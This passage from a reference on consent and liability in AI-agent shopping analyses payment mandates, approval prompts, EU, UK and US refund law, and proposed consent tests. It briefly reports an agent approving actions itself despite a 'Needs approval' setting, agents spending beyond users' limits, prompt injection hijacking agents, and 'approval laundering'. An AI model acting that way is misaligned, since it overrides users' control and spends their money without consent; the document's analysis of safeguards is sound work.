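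EMVCo, the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, has therefore proposed "Intent Services". With these, the companies involved in a payment could register what the consumer authorised, look it up and update it as the agent buys things. EMVCo invited comments on the draft until 30 September, and Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) stresses that it is far from a final set of rules.

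### Turning the Lisbon request into limits

Suppose the Lisbon user also gives dates, and the instruction becomes "Lisbon trip, 12 to 16 May, under €1,200, refundable if possible". Some of this translates easily into limits that software can check.

| The user's words | A limit that software can check | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon trip" | One flight booking and one hotel booking from an approved list | Better options that appear later |
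| "12 to 16 May" | Fly out on 12 May, fly back on 16 May, four hotel nights | Very little |
| "under €1,200" | Payments of less than €1,200 in total | Charges that begin next month |
| "refundable" | Full refund until at least the day before arrival | What the user would accept instead |
| "if possible" | None | – |

AP2 has ready-made limits for the sellers, items, payment method, amount and payment date, but not for travel dates or refund terms. Developers can add a limit by defining its name, its data format and how to check it. A refund limit would also need sellers to supply their terms in a standard form. AP2's sample basket, a $199 pair of sneakers, includes the phrase "30-day returns". A person can understand that, but it wouldn't help in working out what a hotel refunds on 11 May.

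"If possible" is harder to check than a limit. Software can check a limit by looking at one basket, but "if possible" depends on all the rooms the agent left out. The hotel can confirm that its own room is non-refundable, but it can't confirm that the agent found no refundable room elsewhere, and it has no reason to look. The user could instead write "refundable, and ask me if you can't find one within the budget." Software can check that version, but only because it leaves the difficult case for the user to decide.

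AP2's limit on items requires the basket to contain exactly the listed products in the listed quantities, so the purchase would fail if an airline's website added insurance or a lounge membership as an extra item. This protects users better than approval at checkout, which they may give without reading. But the list consists of product codes, so the agent has to do most of the shopping, finding suitable flights and rooms, before the user can sign it.

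The user could leave out the list and set only a price limit, since AP2 doesn't require any particular limit. That would be much less work, but a travel site could then sell the original Lisbon bundle, including the lounge, without breaking the mandate. The bundle's €1,168 price is under the €1,200 limit, and the later €29 charges would be merchant-initiated payments outside the basket.

Even a price limit is difficult to set when a trip involves several sellers. An open checkout mandate with an item list can't yet cover more than one checkout, and each payment mandate belongs to a particular checkout mandate. Unless one travel site sells the whole trip, the user seems to have to divide the €1,200 in advance. Suppose they allow €450 for the flight and €750 for the hotel. The flight costs €420, and the agent finds a refundable room for €775. The total of €1,195 is within the budget, but the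 room exceeds the hotel limit. Limits of €600 and €900 would allow the room, but they would also allow a trip costing €1,500. EMVCo's shared budget could solve this, if companies agree to build it.

### What a valid signature proves

To sign a mandate, software computes a short code, called a hash, from the mandate's contents and signs the hash with a secret key. If anyone later changes €1,200 to €1,300, the contents produce a different hash and the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore proves that whoever controls the key signed exactly this data.

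The user's signature protects the mandate from tampering, but it doesn't prove that the mandate captures what the user meant, because the agent writes the text. Suppose the agent leaves out the user's request for a refundable room and drafts "Hotel in Lisbon, 12 to 16 May, up to €750". The user approves it with a fingerprint, the agent books a non-refundable room, and every check by the hotel and the payment companies succeeds.

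AP2's signed mandates can stop an agent that goes wrong after the user signs from exceeding the user's limits, provided the seller and the payment companies check those limits properly. This protection is valuable, but Google promises too much when it offers mandates as an answer to agents that misunderstand a request, under the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The agent still has to infer the limits before anyone can verify them.

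Some mistakes could come from the software around the agent. The documentation defines a payment's maximum amount in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who confused cents with euros could turn a €1,200 limit into €12 or €120,000, and the signature would still be valid.

The user is supposed to catch errors like these on the trusted surface, which is another confirmation prompt. AP2's documentation includes a sample prompt for a $150 pet rabbit that lists the breed, quantity, price and total, but nothing about returns. A developer who copied it for hotels would leave out the refund terms, which the Lisbon user most needed to see.

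The term "user-signed" can also be misleading. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a credential from an independent company, such as a bank. In another, the agent's provider asks the user and then signs with its own key. The specification even allows one company to play every role, including running the agent, the approval screen and the shop, in which case the signature is mostly that company's own statement that it asked the user.

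The mandates don't need to contain the user's original request, partly because AP2 is meant to keep people's conversations with their agents private. An investigator who has only the mandate "Hotel in Lisbon, up to €750" can't tell that the user mentioned a refund. Verifiable Intent is supposed to include the instructions, which would help if it preserved the user's own words and not just the agent's version.

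### When is it worth asking?

Since limits can't cover everything, the agent will sometimes have to ask. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the user doesn't want the purchase, L is the loss if it goes ahead anyway, d is the chance that the user would notice the problem when asked, and c is the cost of asking. The left-hand side is the loss that a prompt can be expected to prevent.

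The invented figures below apply the rule to the non-refundable Lisbon hotel and to an agent that replaces an out-of-stock coffee with another brand. The user would lose the €540 only if they had to cancel, so a 10% chance of cancelling makes L €54. The value of d, 75%, is about the share of bad requests that volunteers refused with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested. The cost of asking is the user's time at €20 an hour, with two minutes for the hotel and one for the coffee, including the interruption.

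| | Non-refundable hotel | Different coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is unwanted (p) | 30% | 5% |
| Loss if unwanted (L) | €54 | €4 |
| Chance the user notices (d) | 75% | 75% |
| Expected loss prevented | €12.15 | €0.15 |
| Cost of asking (c) | €0.67 | €0.33 |
| Worth asking? | Yes | No |

The value of d was zero for the lounge membership, which the original Lisbon prompt left out. A prompt like that can't prevent the loss, however large, and only wastes the user's time.

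Every unnecessary prompt has a further cost, because habituation lowers d for the prompts that matter. In Anthropic's test, refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose shoppers' attention fell by the same proportion, which would take d from 75% to about 22%. In a busy month with four purchases like the hotel and 60 like the coffee, the two policies would compare like this:

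| Policy | d | Losses prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the four risky purchases | 75% | €48.60 | €2.67 | €45.93 |
| Ask about all 64 | 22% | €16.90 | €22.67 | –€5.77 |

Asking about everything prevents only about a third as much loss as asking about the four risky purchases, and costs more than eight times as much. The real drop in d would probably be smaller, because 64 prompts over a month are less tiring than 50 in one session, and attention partly recovers between days. But even if d fell only to 50%, asking about everything would still prevent less loss.

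The main difficulty is estimating p, the probability that the user doesn't want the purchase. An agent that has misunderstood the user will usually be confident that the purchase is wanted, so it is unlikely to ask when it most needs to. Its provider may also prefer a low estimate, since a prompt can lose a sale, while the user bears much of the loss from an unwanted purchase. Fixed triggers, such as a new seller, a recurring charge or an item the user never mentioned, are cruder than a probability but don't depend on the agent's confidence that it understood the user.

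### What current agents offer

Few agents choose carefully what to ask users. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users often or to make decisions automatically, in ways users could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve each action that needed permission and gave them no way to do so in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an optional automatic reviewer, but users could only turn it on for all tools or none.

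Anthropic's Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user. In one test it created an email draft this way and, when asked, explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Many users would be glad not to approve something as harmless as a draft, but a shopper who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to approve each action.

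Michael and Roesner tested these products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. They tested general permissions, such as access to email, but not checkout screens.

The 21 proposals were more varied. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, eleven expressed permissions in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced them by predictable means, such as ordinary code, rather than an AI model's judgement. None did all three fully. AP2 does fairly well on precision and enforcement, but somebody still has to turn a vague wish into product codes and amounts. Five proposals avoid that work by having an AI model predict what the user would allow, which brings back the risk of a wrong guess.

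Users also need to be able to change permissions when their wishes change, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them alter or withdraw permissions later. In two others, the agent learned from the user's decisions, but the user could not undo what it had learned. Someone who once accepted a non-refundable room because they were certain they would travel could find that the agent had stopped looking for refundable ones. The commercial agents mostly did better, although Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no setting for withdrawing its access to a folder during a session.

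### Matching the approval to the risk

Tiered approval is a compromise between asking every time and never asking. The agent handles minor purchases within the user's limits, reports larger ones that the user can still undo, and asks before doing anything serious and hard to reverse. Muse uses a simple version, treating low-risk tasks separately from purchases. Tiered approval also fits the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), whose ten principles for managing agents' risks include human oversight and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

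| Purchase | If the user doesn't want it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The usual groceries | Small loss | Buy within limits and send a receipt |
| Refundable flight within the budget | Large loss, but the user can cancel | Buy and send a notice with a cancel button |
| Non-refundable hotel | Large loss that the user can't undo | Ask first |
| Lounge membership | Small loss every month until the user notices | Ask first |

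The lounge is in the bottom row even though it costs nothing today and the user can cancel at any time. Judged only by today's price, it would be in the top row with the groceries, or beside the flight if judged only by the right to cancel. But a right to cancel is of little use to someone who doesn't know they have subscribed. A notice after the purchase, like a prompt before it, only helps if the user reads it. A notice works better for the flight, which the user asked for and will expect to hear about.

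An agent could also stay in a low tier by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. Ten €29 tickets cost €290, so the tier needs to be based on the total of related purchases. One provider's software can track that total fairly easily, but tracking it across several wallets and agents would require something like EMVCo's shared record.

### Limits set before anyone knows the facts

The best argument for advance limits is that they don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. The user sets a budget once, away from a seller's countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, and ordinary software then applies it consistently. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page takes control of an agent, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent might still book the worst hotel on the approved list,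 but the limits would stop it from buying a €5,000 watch.

The best argument against instructions given in advance is that the user has to decide before seeing any offers. In March, nobody knows whether a refundable room in May will cost €20 more or €300 more. A user who waits until the agent has found the rooms can compare the two prices and choose. Every part of a bundle can also fall within the user's limits even when those limits don't address a trade-off between the parts, such as the one between the car and the refund.

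Limits probably grow over time too, because users raise a limit when it blocks a purchase they want, but nothing prompts them to lower one that is too loose. Someone who raises a grocery limit to €400 for a party in June may still have that limit in November. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour. An hour is enough to buy sneakers, but too short for someone waiting weeks for a cheaper flight.

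The little direct evidence suggests caution about replacing approval at checkout with advance instructions. In Yan's experiment, advance rules let through more excessive actions than case-by-case approval did, but this was one small study, and better-designed rules might have done better.

For the Lisbon trip, the user could combine the two methods by signing strict limits on the dates, the total price and any extras, and having the agent ask only if it can't find a refundable room. Because each mandate can succeed or fail on its own, an agent that paid for the flight first could leave the user with a ticket to Lisbon and nowhere to stay. The agent should check every basket against its limits before paying for any of them, and ask about the hotel while the user can still call off the trip.

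## Who pays when the user approved something they did not want?

Even an agent that follows strict limits and asks at the right moments will sometimes buy things its user didn't want, and somebody then has to bear the cost. Who that is depends mainly on what the user approved. Consider three versions of the Lisbon purchase:

- The user never approved it. A criminal takes over the agent and books a hotel with the user's card.
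- The agent exceeded its instructions. The user let it spend up to €1,200 without asking, and it paid a travel site €1,400.
- The user approved a bundle without noticing a defect. They tapped "Confirm" on €1,168 and later found out about the lounge membership and the non-refundable room.

A bank will usually have to refund the booking the criminal made, but rarely something the user approved by mistake. In that case, the user has to turn to the sellers or the agent's provider. The law is least clear about the €1,400 payment.

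### When a European bank has to refund

Under Article 73 of PSD2, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. Article 71 requires the customer to report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months.

Under Article 74, the bank can make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a stolen card or password. The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their security details. But if the bank didn't require SCA, the customer pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. Article 107 (official text on EUR-Lex) allows a bank's terms and conditions to depart from these rules only in the customer's favour, unless the law explicitly provides otherwise.

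If the customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 makes the bank prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the record doesn't necessarily prove authorisation, because someone can use the right credentials without the account holder's consent. In *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026), Berryman reports that card fraud teams have become warier of successful authentication, since a fraudster may have been coaching the customer over the phone.

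This rule doesn't help the original Lisbon user, who touched the sensor and meant to pay €1,168. The €1,400 payment is harder to settle because it depends on whether the user authenticated it. If they did, the bank has their consent, whatever they had told the agent. If the agent used a saved card and nobody authenticated the payment, the user can argue that they never consented to more than €1,200. The bank might reply that giving card details to an agent was grossly negligent, but that argument fails if the bank didn't require SCA.

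Article 76 gives customers eight weeks to reclaim a payment they did authorise if the seller initiated it, the authorisation didn't specify an exact amount, and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This could apply to the lounge membership if the user saved a card on a screen that showed €0. If they never authorised the lounge company to charge them, the 13-month limit for unauthorised payments applies.

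A user who discovers the membership just after the fifth €29 charge could recover only the last two charges (€58) under Article 76, but all five (€145) if the charges were unauthorised.

### What the PSR would change

The Council of the European Union's April text keeps most of this system but makes several changes in the customer's favour.

| | PSD2 | PSR, April text |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time to report a payment | 13 months | 18 months |
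| What the bank must prove | It authenticated the payment | The customer authorised the payment |
| Payments exempt from SCA | Customer bears no loss if their own bank didn't require SCA | Also protects the customer if the seller's payment provider used an exemption |
| Customer's account of events | No specific rule | The bank must ask for it before concluding that the customer authorised the payment |
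| Bank suspects the customer of fraud | No fixed deadline for its investigation | 15 business days to refund or explain its refusal |

The most important change for agents is in what the bank must prove. A bank can prove authentication from its own records, but to prove authorisation it may need to know which limits the user set or what the agent's screen showed. The agent's provider holds that information, so banks would have a good reason to ask for it.

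Providers of some agents may themselves have to prove that the user authorised a payment. The law firm Ashurst asks whether a provider whose agent starts payments directly from bank accounts would need a licence as a payment initiation service. A licensed provider would have to prove authorisation for its own part in the process.

Article 49 of the April text also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. The obvious target is a criminal with stolen credentials, but the wording is broader, and a user could argue that it covers an agent that spent €1,400 instead of €1,200. The bank would probably answer that the user had consented to the agent acting for them, and a court would have to decide how far that consent went.

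Berryman points out another route to a refund, under which the customer's bank would have to refund a payment unless it could give the customer evidence that both sides' payment providers had monitored the payment for fraud. Without that evidence, the bank would owe the refund even if the customer had authorised the payment, unless the customer had committed fraud. Read literally, the rule could cover a hotel room that the user approved and later regretted. But a bank with good records would easily defeat the claim, so the rule is a poor remedy for a misleading prompt.

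### The United Kingdom

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* is the UK's version of PSD2. Under Regulation 67, as under Article 64 of PSD2, the payer must consent in the form agreed with their payment provider. The user's private instructions to an agent aren't obviously part of that form.

The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an agent with a budget of £100 a month. The user hasn't specifically authorised any payment, so it is unclear which ones are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, beginning with whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits. One could also treat the budget as consent to a series of payments, but Regulation 67 doesn't specify how precisely the user must define the series.

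British shoppers have better protection than PSD2 requires in one respect. For most distance contracts, including online purchases, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. Insurance is among the exceptions. A shopper who carelessly gave an agent their password could still get a full refund if the payment was unauthorised.

These rules may change. In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), the law firm Ashfords reports that the government consulted in July on whether agents require new rules on authentication, consent and liability. The government's plan for AI in financial services calls uncertainty about liability a material barrier to adoption. The Financial Conduct Authority currently has no separate regime for agent payments, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting.

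Ashfords thinks the hardest cases are those where an agent stays within a broad permission but does something the user didn't reasonably expect, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. In these cases, the firm would ask whether the agent acted within "the substance of the authority it was given". That test would make "refundable if possible" relevant to the Lisbon dispute, whereas the bank's authentication record does not.

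### Debit cards, credit cards and errors in the United States

American debit cards fall under Regulation E, which defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else started without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. The bank must prove that the consumer authorised the transfer. Consumers who report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pay no more than $50. After that the limit is usually $500, but if they leave an unauthorised transfer on their statement unreported for more than 60 days, there is no limit for transfers made after that.

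Regulation E has an exception that could remove this protection from people who use agents. A consumer who gives someone else their card or login is liable for whatever that person does with it, even beyond the permission given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The exception makes sense for a relative who borrows a card and overspends. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group of US retail banks, warns that it could also make consumers pay for their agents' mistakes. The exception doesn't apply if someone obtained the card by fraud or robbery, but it is unclear who is liable if the user willingly gave an agent the card and a criminal then hijacked the agent.

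Credit-card holders are liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". An agent that spends $1,400 instead of $1,200 may well have apparent authority, since the seller sees only a valid card. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but that wouldn't help with the Lisbon hotel, which delivered the room it sold.

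The major card networks voluntarily give users more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised payments and additional rights to reverse charges. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will move payments to newer systems, such as stablecoins, that lack these protections. Banks benefit from keeping payments on cards, but the risk is real, and few users would ask which payment system their agent had chosen.

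Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Lisbon user therefore can't escape the lounge contract just by proving that no human read it.

Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's software and that software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. After discovering the error, they must promptly notify the other party and take reasonable steps to return what they received. They also must not have benefited from what they received. Companies can't remove this right by contract.

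The simplest example is a buyer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website and never gets a chance to check the order. A confirmation screen that repeats the full order would normally defeat the buyer's claim. The Lisbon prompt gives the user much less chance to correct anything. But the user's own agent dealt with the lounge company's website, so it isn't clear that the user made an error in dealing with *another party's* software. The user might argue that the agent really belongs to its provider. Even then, the lounge company would object that the confirmation screen wasn't its own.

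American officials and banks discussed these gaps for much of 2026. The Federal Reserve's Christopher Waller addressed them in September, in remarks covered by PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026). According to that article, banks must add another layer to the usual check that a person is allowed to pay. The same month, a group of global banks published principles for shopping agents and warned of safety risks, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

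PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a bank conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new federal rules are unlikely in the short term and suggests that the industry write its own, as the card networks did.

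### Cancelling after the purchase

A consumer who buys online in the EU usually has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. This right mostly doesn't cover travel, where it would solve many problems with agents. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, it doesn't apply to passenger transport, or to hotel stays and car hire for specific dates. A hotel that had to accept free cancellations two days before arrival would struggle to resell the room. The separate withdrawal right for insurance excludes travel policies shorter than a month, so the 14-day refund on the rewritten Lisbon screen would have to come from the insurer's own terms.

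The lounge membership has no fixed date, so the user can probably withdraw from it, and they may get a second chance to do so. In *Sofatutor* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online learning platform whose free trial turned into a paid subscription. It held that customers normally have one withdrawal period, which begins when they sign up. But if the seller didn't clearly tell them that they would have to pay after the trial, they get another 14 days when the paid period begins. The lounge company might claim that it told the user by telling their agent. If courts accepted that, people who shop through agents would lose a protection that other shoppers have.

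### Is the agent's provider a travel company?

The 2015 Package Travel Directive could give the user much stronger rights. A package combines at least two types of travel service, such as a flight and a hotel, for the same trip. Services bought under separate contracts with each seller can still form a package if the traveller selected them at a single point of sale before agreeing to pay, or paid a total price. The Lisbon bundle, with its flight, hotel and car for one price, looks very much like a package. The insurance and the lounge membership are probably not part of it.

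The organiser, which is the business that combines and sells a package, is responsible for the performance of every travel service in it, even those that other companies provide. It must also protect the traveller's money if the organiser becomes insolvent. The traveller can cancel at any time before departure for a reasonable fee, although that fee may be close to the full price if the organiser can't recover anything from the hotel. A business that agrees to arrange a package is also liable for errors during booking. Choosing a non-refundable room when a refundable one fitted the user's instruction could arguably be such an error.

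The provider would reply that it sells nothing and only helps the user to buy. That is plausible if the agent visits each seller's website and pays with the user's card, but much less so if the provider takes one payment, adds a margin or earns commission from the hotel. In *Club-Tour* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a trip could be a package even if a travel agency put it together to a customer's specifications, so the provider would need to do more than point out that the user asked for Lisbon.

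Splitting the approval into five separate prompts would give the user more control over the bundle but could reduce these rights. If the user selects and pays for each service separately, the trip may be only a "linked travel arrangement", whose seller has far fewer duties. The law shouldn't discourage companies from offering a single screen with removable items, like the rewritten Lisbon one.

### What the Lisbon user could recover

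The table shows how these EU rules apply to the original purchase, assuming that the bundle isn't a package and that the airline and car-hire firm allow refunds, as they do on the rewritten screen.

| Item | Refund from the bank? | 14-day right to withdraw? | Best remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, €420 | No | No | Cancel under the airline's terms |
| Hotel, €540 | No | No | Claim against the agent's provider |
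| Car hire, €160 | No | No | Cancel under the car-hire firm's terms |
| Insurance, €48 | No | No, for a policy shorter than a month | Reclaim it as an extra that the seller added by default |
| Lounge, €29 a month | Yes, if the user authorised no charges; perhaps, if they authorised no exact amount | Probably | Cancel, then dispute the charges |

An unlawful order button could also free the user from some of the contracts, including the one with the hotel, but that depends on whether the agent's "Confirm" counts as the order. A refund from the bank wouldn't cancel a valid contract, so the seller could still demand the money.

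The hotel is therefore the item most likely to leave the user with a loss. EU consumer law entitles people harmed by misleading practices to remedies including compensation, so the user could claim against the provider for leaving out the refund terms. They would have to show that the omission caused the loss, for example because a refundable room was available and they would have chosen it. Few people would go to court over €540. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium also expected few small claims against agents' providers in the United States, partly because of legal costs and clauses that block class actions.

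### Who should bear the loss?

If users bear the loss once they tap to approve, a provider gains by collecting approvals and may lose money by informing people. As a rough example, suppose a provider earns €10 on each completed bundle, and 20 in every 1,000 bundles contain an unwanted €319 membership. At the approval rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, replacing the plain prompt with the consequences screen would prevent about six of those memberships but lose the provider 64 sales.

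| Who bears the €319 loss | Lost commission | Saved refunds | Provider's gain from the better screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | €640 | €0 | –€640 |
| Provider | €640 | €1,965 | €1,325 |

If the provider bore about €104 of each loss, or roughly a third, it would break even. Some users who refused a good bundle would presumably buy another one later, so a smaller share might be enough for that. A provider that cares about its reputation might use the better screen anyway, but users can't easily penalise it for charges they never notice.

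Another argument for making providers pay is that they can see errors across thousands of purchases, while each user sees only their own. The history of payments also suggests that protecting customers can help a new technology spread. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the liability limits that Congress introduced in 1978 with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

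But if providers are fully liable, a user who can return any trip at the provider's expense has little reason to mention that they want a refundable room. They could also change their mind about the holiday and blame the agent. With the consequences screen, about 841 of the 1,000 users in the example would buy a bundle they were happy with. If just one in 100 of them falsely claimed €319, the provider would pay about €2,700, compared with €1,500 for the five or so genuine claims. Honest customers would pay for this through higher fees. Ashfords similarly warns that holding providers responsible for every unexpected result could make useful automation uneconomic.

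Payment law deals with carelessness and fraud by leaving small losses with the customer and refusing refunds to people who lie. The comparison with agent purchases isn't perfect, because people who report a stolen card are rarely trying to get out of a purchase they made themselves. Good records would help more. If the provider keeps the user's instruction and a copy of the screen, a user who was plainly told "No refund" will find it hard to claim otherwise.

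A fairer rule than either extreme would make the provider pay when its agent departed from the user's instruction and the screen didn't disclose it. The user would bear the loss if the screen made the departure clear and they approved it. Under this rule, the Lisbon provider would pay for the lounge membership. It would also owe compensation for the hotel if a refundable room had been available within the budget. A user who wrote only "book me something nice" would have a much weaker claim. The rule would still need a strict test of what counts as clear, or providers could avoid paying by putting "non-refundable" at the bottom of a long list.

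## What would a checkable consent standard require?

Providers can be made to pay for departures their screens didn't clearly disclose only if someone can decide what counts as clear. Several organisations have proposed rules for how agents should get users' approval. Most of these rules would let a checker establish that the agent asked the user, but not that the user's answer was meaningful consent.

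### What outsiders could test in existing proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model laws for governments to adopt. Its April 2025 rules on "digital assistants" for consumer contracts have 25 articles, which cover how companies design and supply these assistants and the contracts that consumers make through them (ELI, 2025). The duties scale with the size of the business.

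Article 6 is the main rule on consent. According to ELI's account of a webinar on the rules, it requires a supplier to have the assistant seek confirmation, give the consumer a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. A tester could find out in a few minutes which of these an agent offers. But the original Lisbon prompt has a confirmation step, so it seems to satisfy Article 6.

Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. That would help the Lisbon user more, but a court would have to apply it case by case. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some of the provisions might be too rigid.

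Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, proposes "circuit-breakers" that would be easier to test, such as requiring a new human confirmation above a certain value or for certain products. Busch helped draft the ELI rules and wrote this paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. An outsider could test a value limit by having the agent buy something just over it. Busch also proposes "compliance by protocol", which means writing consumer-law duties into the technical standards that agents and sellers share. A protocol could guarantee that the refund terms appear on the user's screen, but not that the user reads them.

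Consumer bodies have mostly stated aims. DECO's *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from a Portuguese consumer organisation, calls for explicit consent mechanisms suited to digital environments. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) lists mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, strong audit logs and clear liability when an agent exceeds its instructions. It also warns that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at spotting errors, but it doesn't propose measuring this. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* comes closest to a checkable standard, with a plan to evaluate agents against "measurable consumer outcomes". The organisation is still working on the principles with Stanford University.

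In industry practice, it is also easier to test whether a prompt appears than what effect it has. Bengio and colleagues describe several systems that pause before important actions and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. A Singapore government framework lists four triggers for such a pause: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That policy relies on data about the agent's performance, and a company could follow it without learning whether its users notice mistakes.

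Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the user's attention by requiring that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. But shopping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article wouldn't normally cover the Lisbon agent. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since training about automation bias didn't reduce errors of omission in the cockpit experiments. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no technical guidance on consent in transactions between agents, according to *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a technical model to fill that gap.

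| Proposal | What an outsider could test now | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ELI's Article 6 | Whether the user can confirm, object or opt out | Whether they understood what they confirmed |
| Busch's circuit-breakers | Whether a large purchase triggers a new prompt | Whether the prompt stops bad purchases |
| UK authority's safeguards | Whether risky actions need confirmation | Whether users are losing the ability to spot errors |
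| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether a person can override or stop the system | Whether they would notice a reason to |

### Eight tests

The eight tests below are this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. They measure the six conditions for meaningful approval and apply to purchases that an agent asks its user to approve. The pass marks are choices, not research findings, and a regulator could reasonably set them higher for holidays than for groceries.

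| Test | Measure | Suggested pass mark | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Differences between the screen and the orders and charges that follow | None in 299 purchases | Anyone with an account |
| Disclosure | Material terms and departures from the instruction that the screen leaves out | None in 59 bundles | Anyone with an account |
| Removal | Items the user can drop on the first screen without losing the others | Every item available separately | Anyone with an account |
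| Refusal | Taps and time needed to refuse, compared with accepting | No more than accepting | Anyone with an account |
| Recall | Users who can state the main terms after approving | 80% for each term | Independent researchers |
| Planted errors | Users who notice a deliberate error, and users who wrongly reject a correct bundle | Over 80% notice; under 10% wrongly reject | An auditor with access to the provider's system |
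| Frequency | Approval prompts per user | At most 30 a month for 95% of users | An auditor with access to the provider's logs |
| Withdrawal and record | Steps needed to stop future charges, and whether a stranger can reconstruct the purchase | No more steps than approving; five minutes to reconstruct | Anyone with an account |

**Match.** The purchase must match what the confirmation screen showed. To check this, a tester saves the screen, lets the purchase go through and compares the screen with the sellers' confirmations and the next few months of card statements. If 299 purchases in a row match, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% go wrong. The test is needed in addition to the bank's checks because dynamic linking covers the amount and the payee but not the dates or the type of room. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering" in coding agents,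 where the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. The easiest way to game the test is to show less detail, because a screen showing only "Lisbon trip" would match almost any trip to Lisbon.

**Disclosure.** This test closes that loophole by checking whether the approval screen omits facts that matter to the user. In the experiment with four approval screens, most of the fall in bad approvals came from giving people more information. Before using the agent, the tester writes an instruction and lists the facts that would matter to someone who had written it. The tester then compares the screen with the sellers' own terms. If the screens for 59 bundles in a row omit none of those facts, the tester can be 95% confident that the omission rate is below 5%. This standard is looser than the one for matching because someone has to read all the terms.

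A fact should count only if it appears without scrolling or following a link. Otherwise, a provider could pass by listing everything and burying the refund terms on line 40. A provider could also write "unknown" beside anything awkward, so the tester should report how often "unknown" appears when the seller's page gives the answer. The test still has to allow some unknowns, because otherwise the agent would have to guess or give up. When Hossain and colleagues' program had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain action, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

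**Removal.** The controls for removing items have to be on the first screen, because hardly anyone made selective choices when cookie banners put the controls further back. The tester removes each item in turn and checks that the others stay the same. A provider could discourage removal by raising the price of the flight whenever the user drops the lounge. Some package discounts are genuine, so the tester should compare the new price with the airline's own price for the flight alone.

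**Refusal.** Removing "reject all" from the first page of a cookie banner raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, so even one extra step matters. A provider may make acceptance slower, for example by locking the button beside "No refund", but may not make refusal slower. A provider could get around this by accepting a refusal and offering the lounge again the next day, so the tester should keep using the account for a month and count repeated offers of anything the user has refused.

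In a **recall** test, researchers ask users a few minutes after they approve a bundle, without the screen in view, what they will pay today, what they will pay later and which parts are refundable. Users scored just over 80% on comprehension with the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, so the pass mark looks achievable, but only just. The questions need to be about facts, because Yan's participants felt in control even when they approved excessive actions. They should also cover only terms that matter to the user's instruction, so someone who left the choice of hotel to the agent shouldn't fail for forgetting its name.

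A provider that wrote its own questions would probably ask about the price, which people remember. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate how many users understood. If half of users know the answer and the rest guess among four options, 62.5% will get it right.

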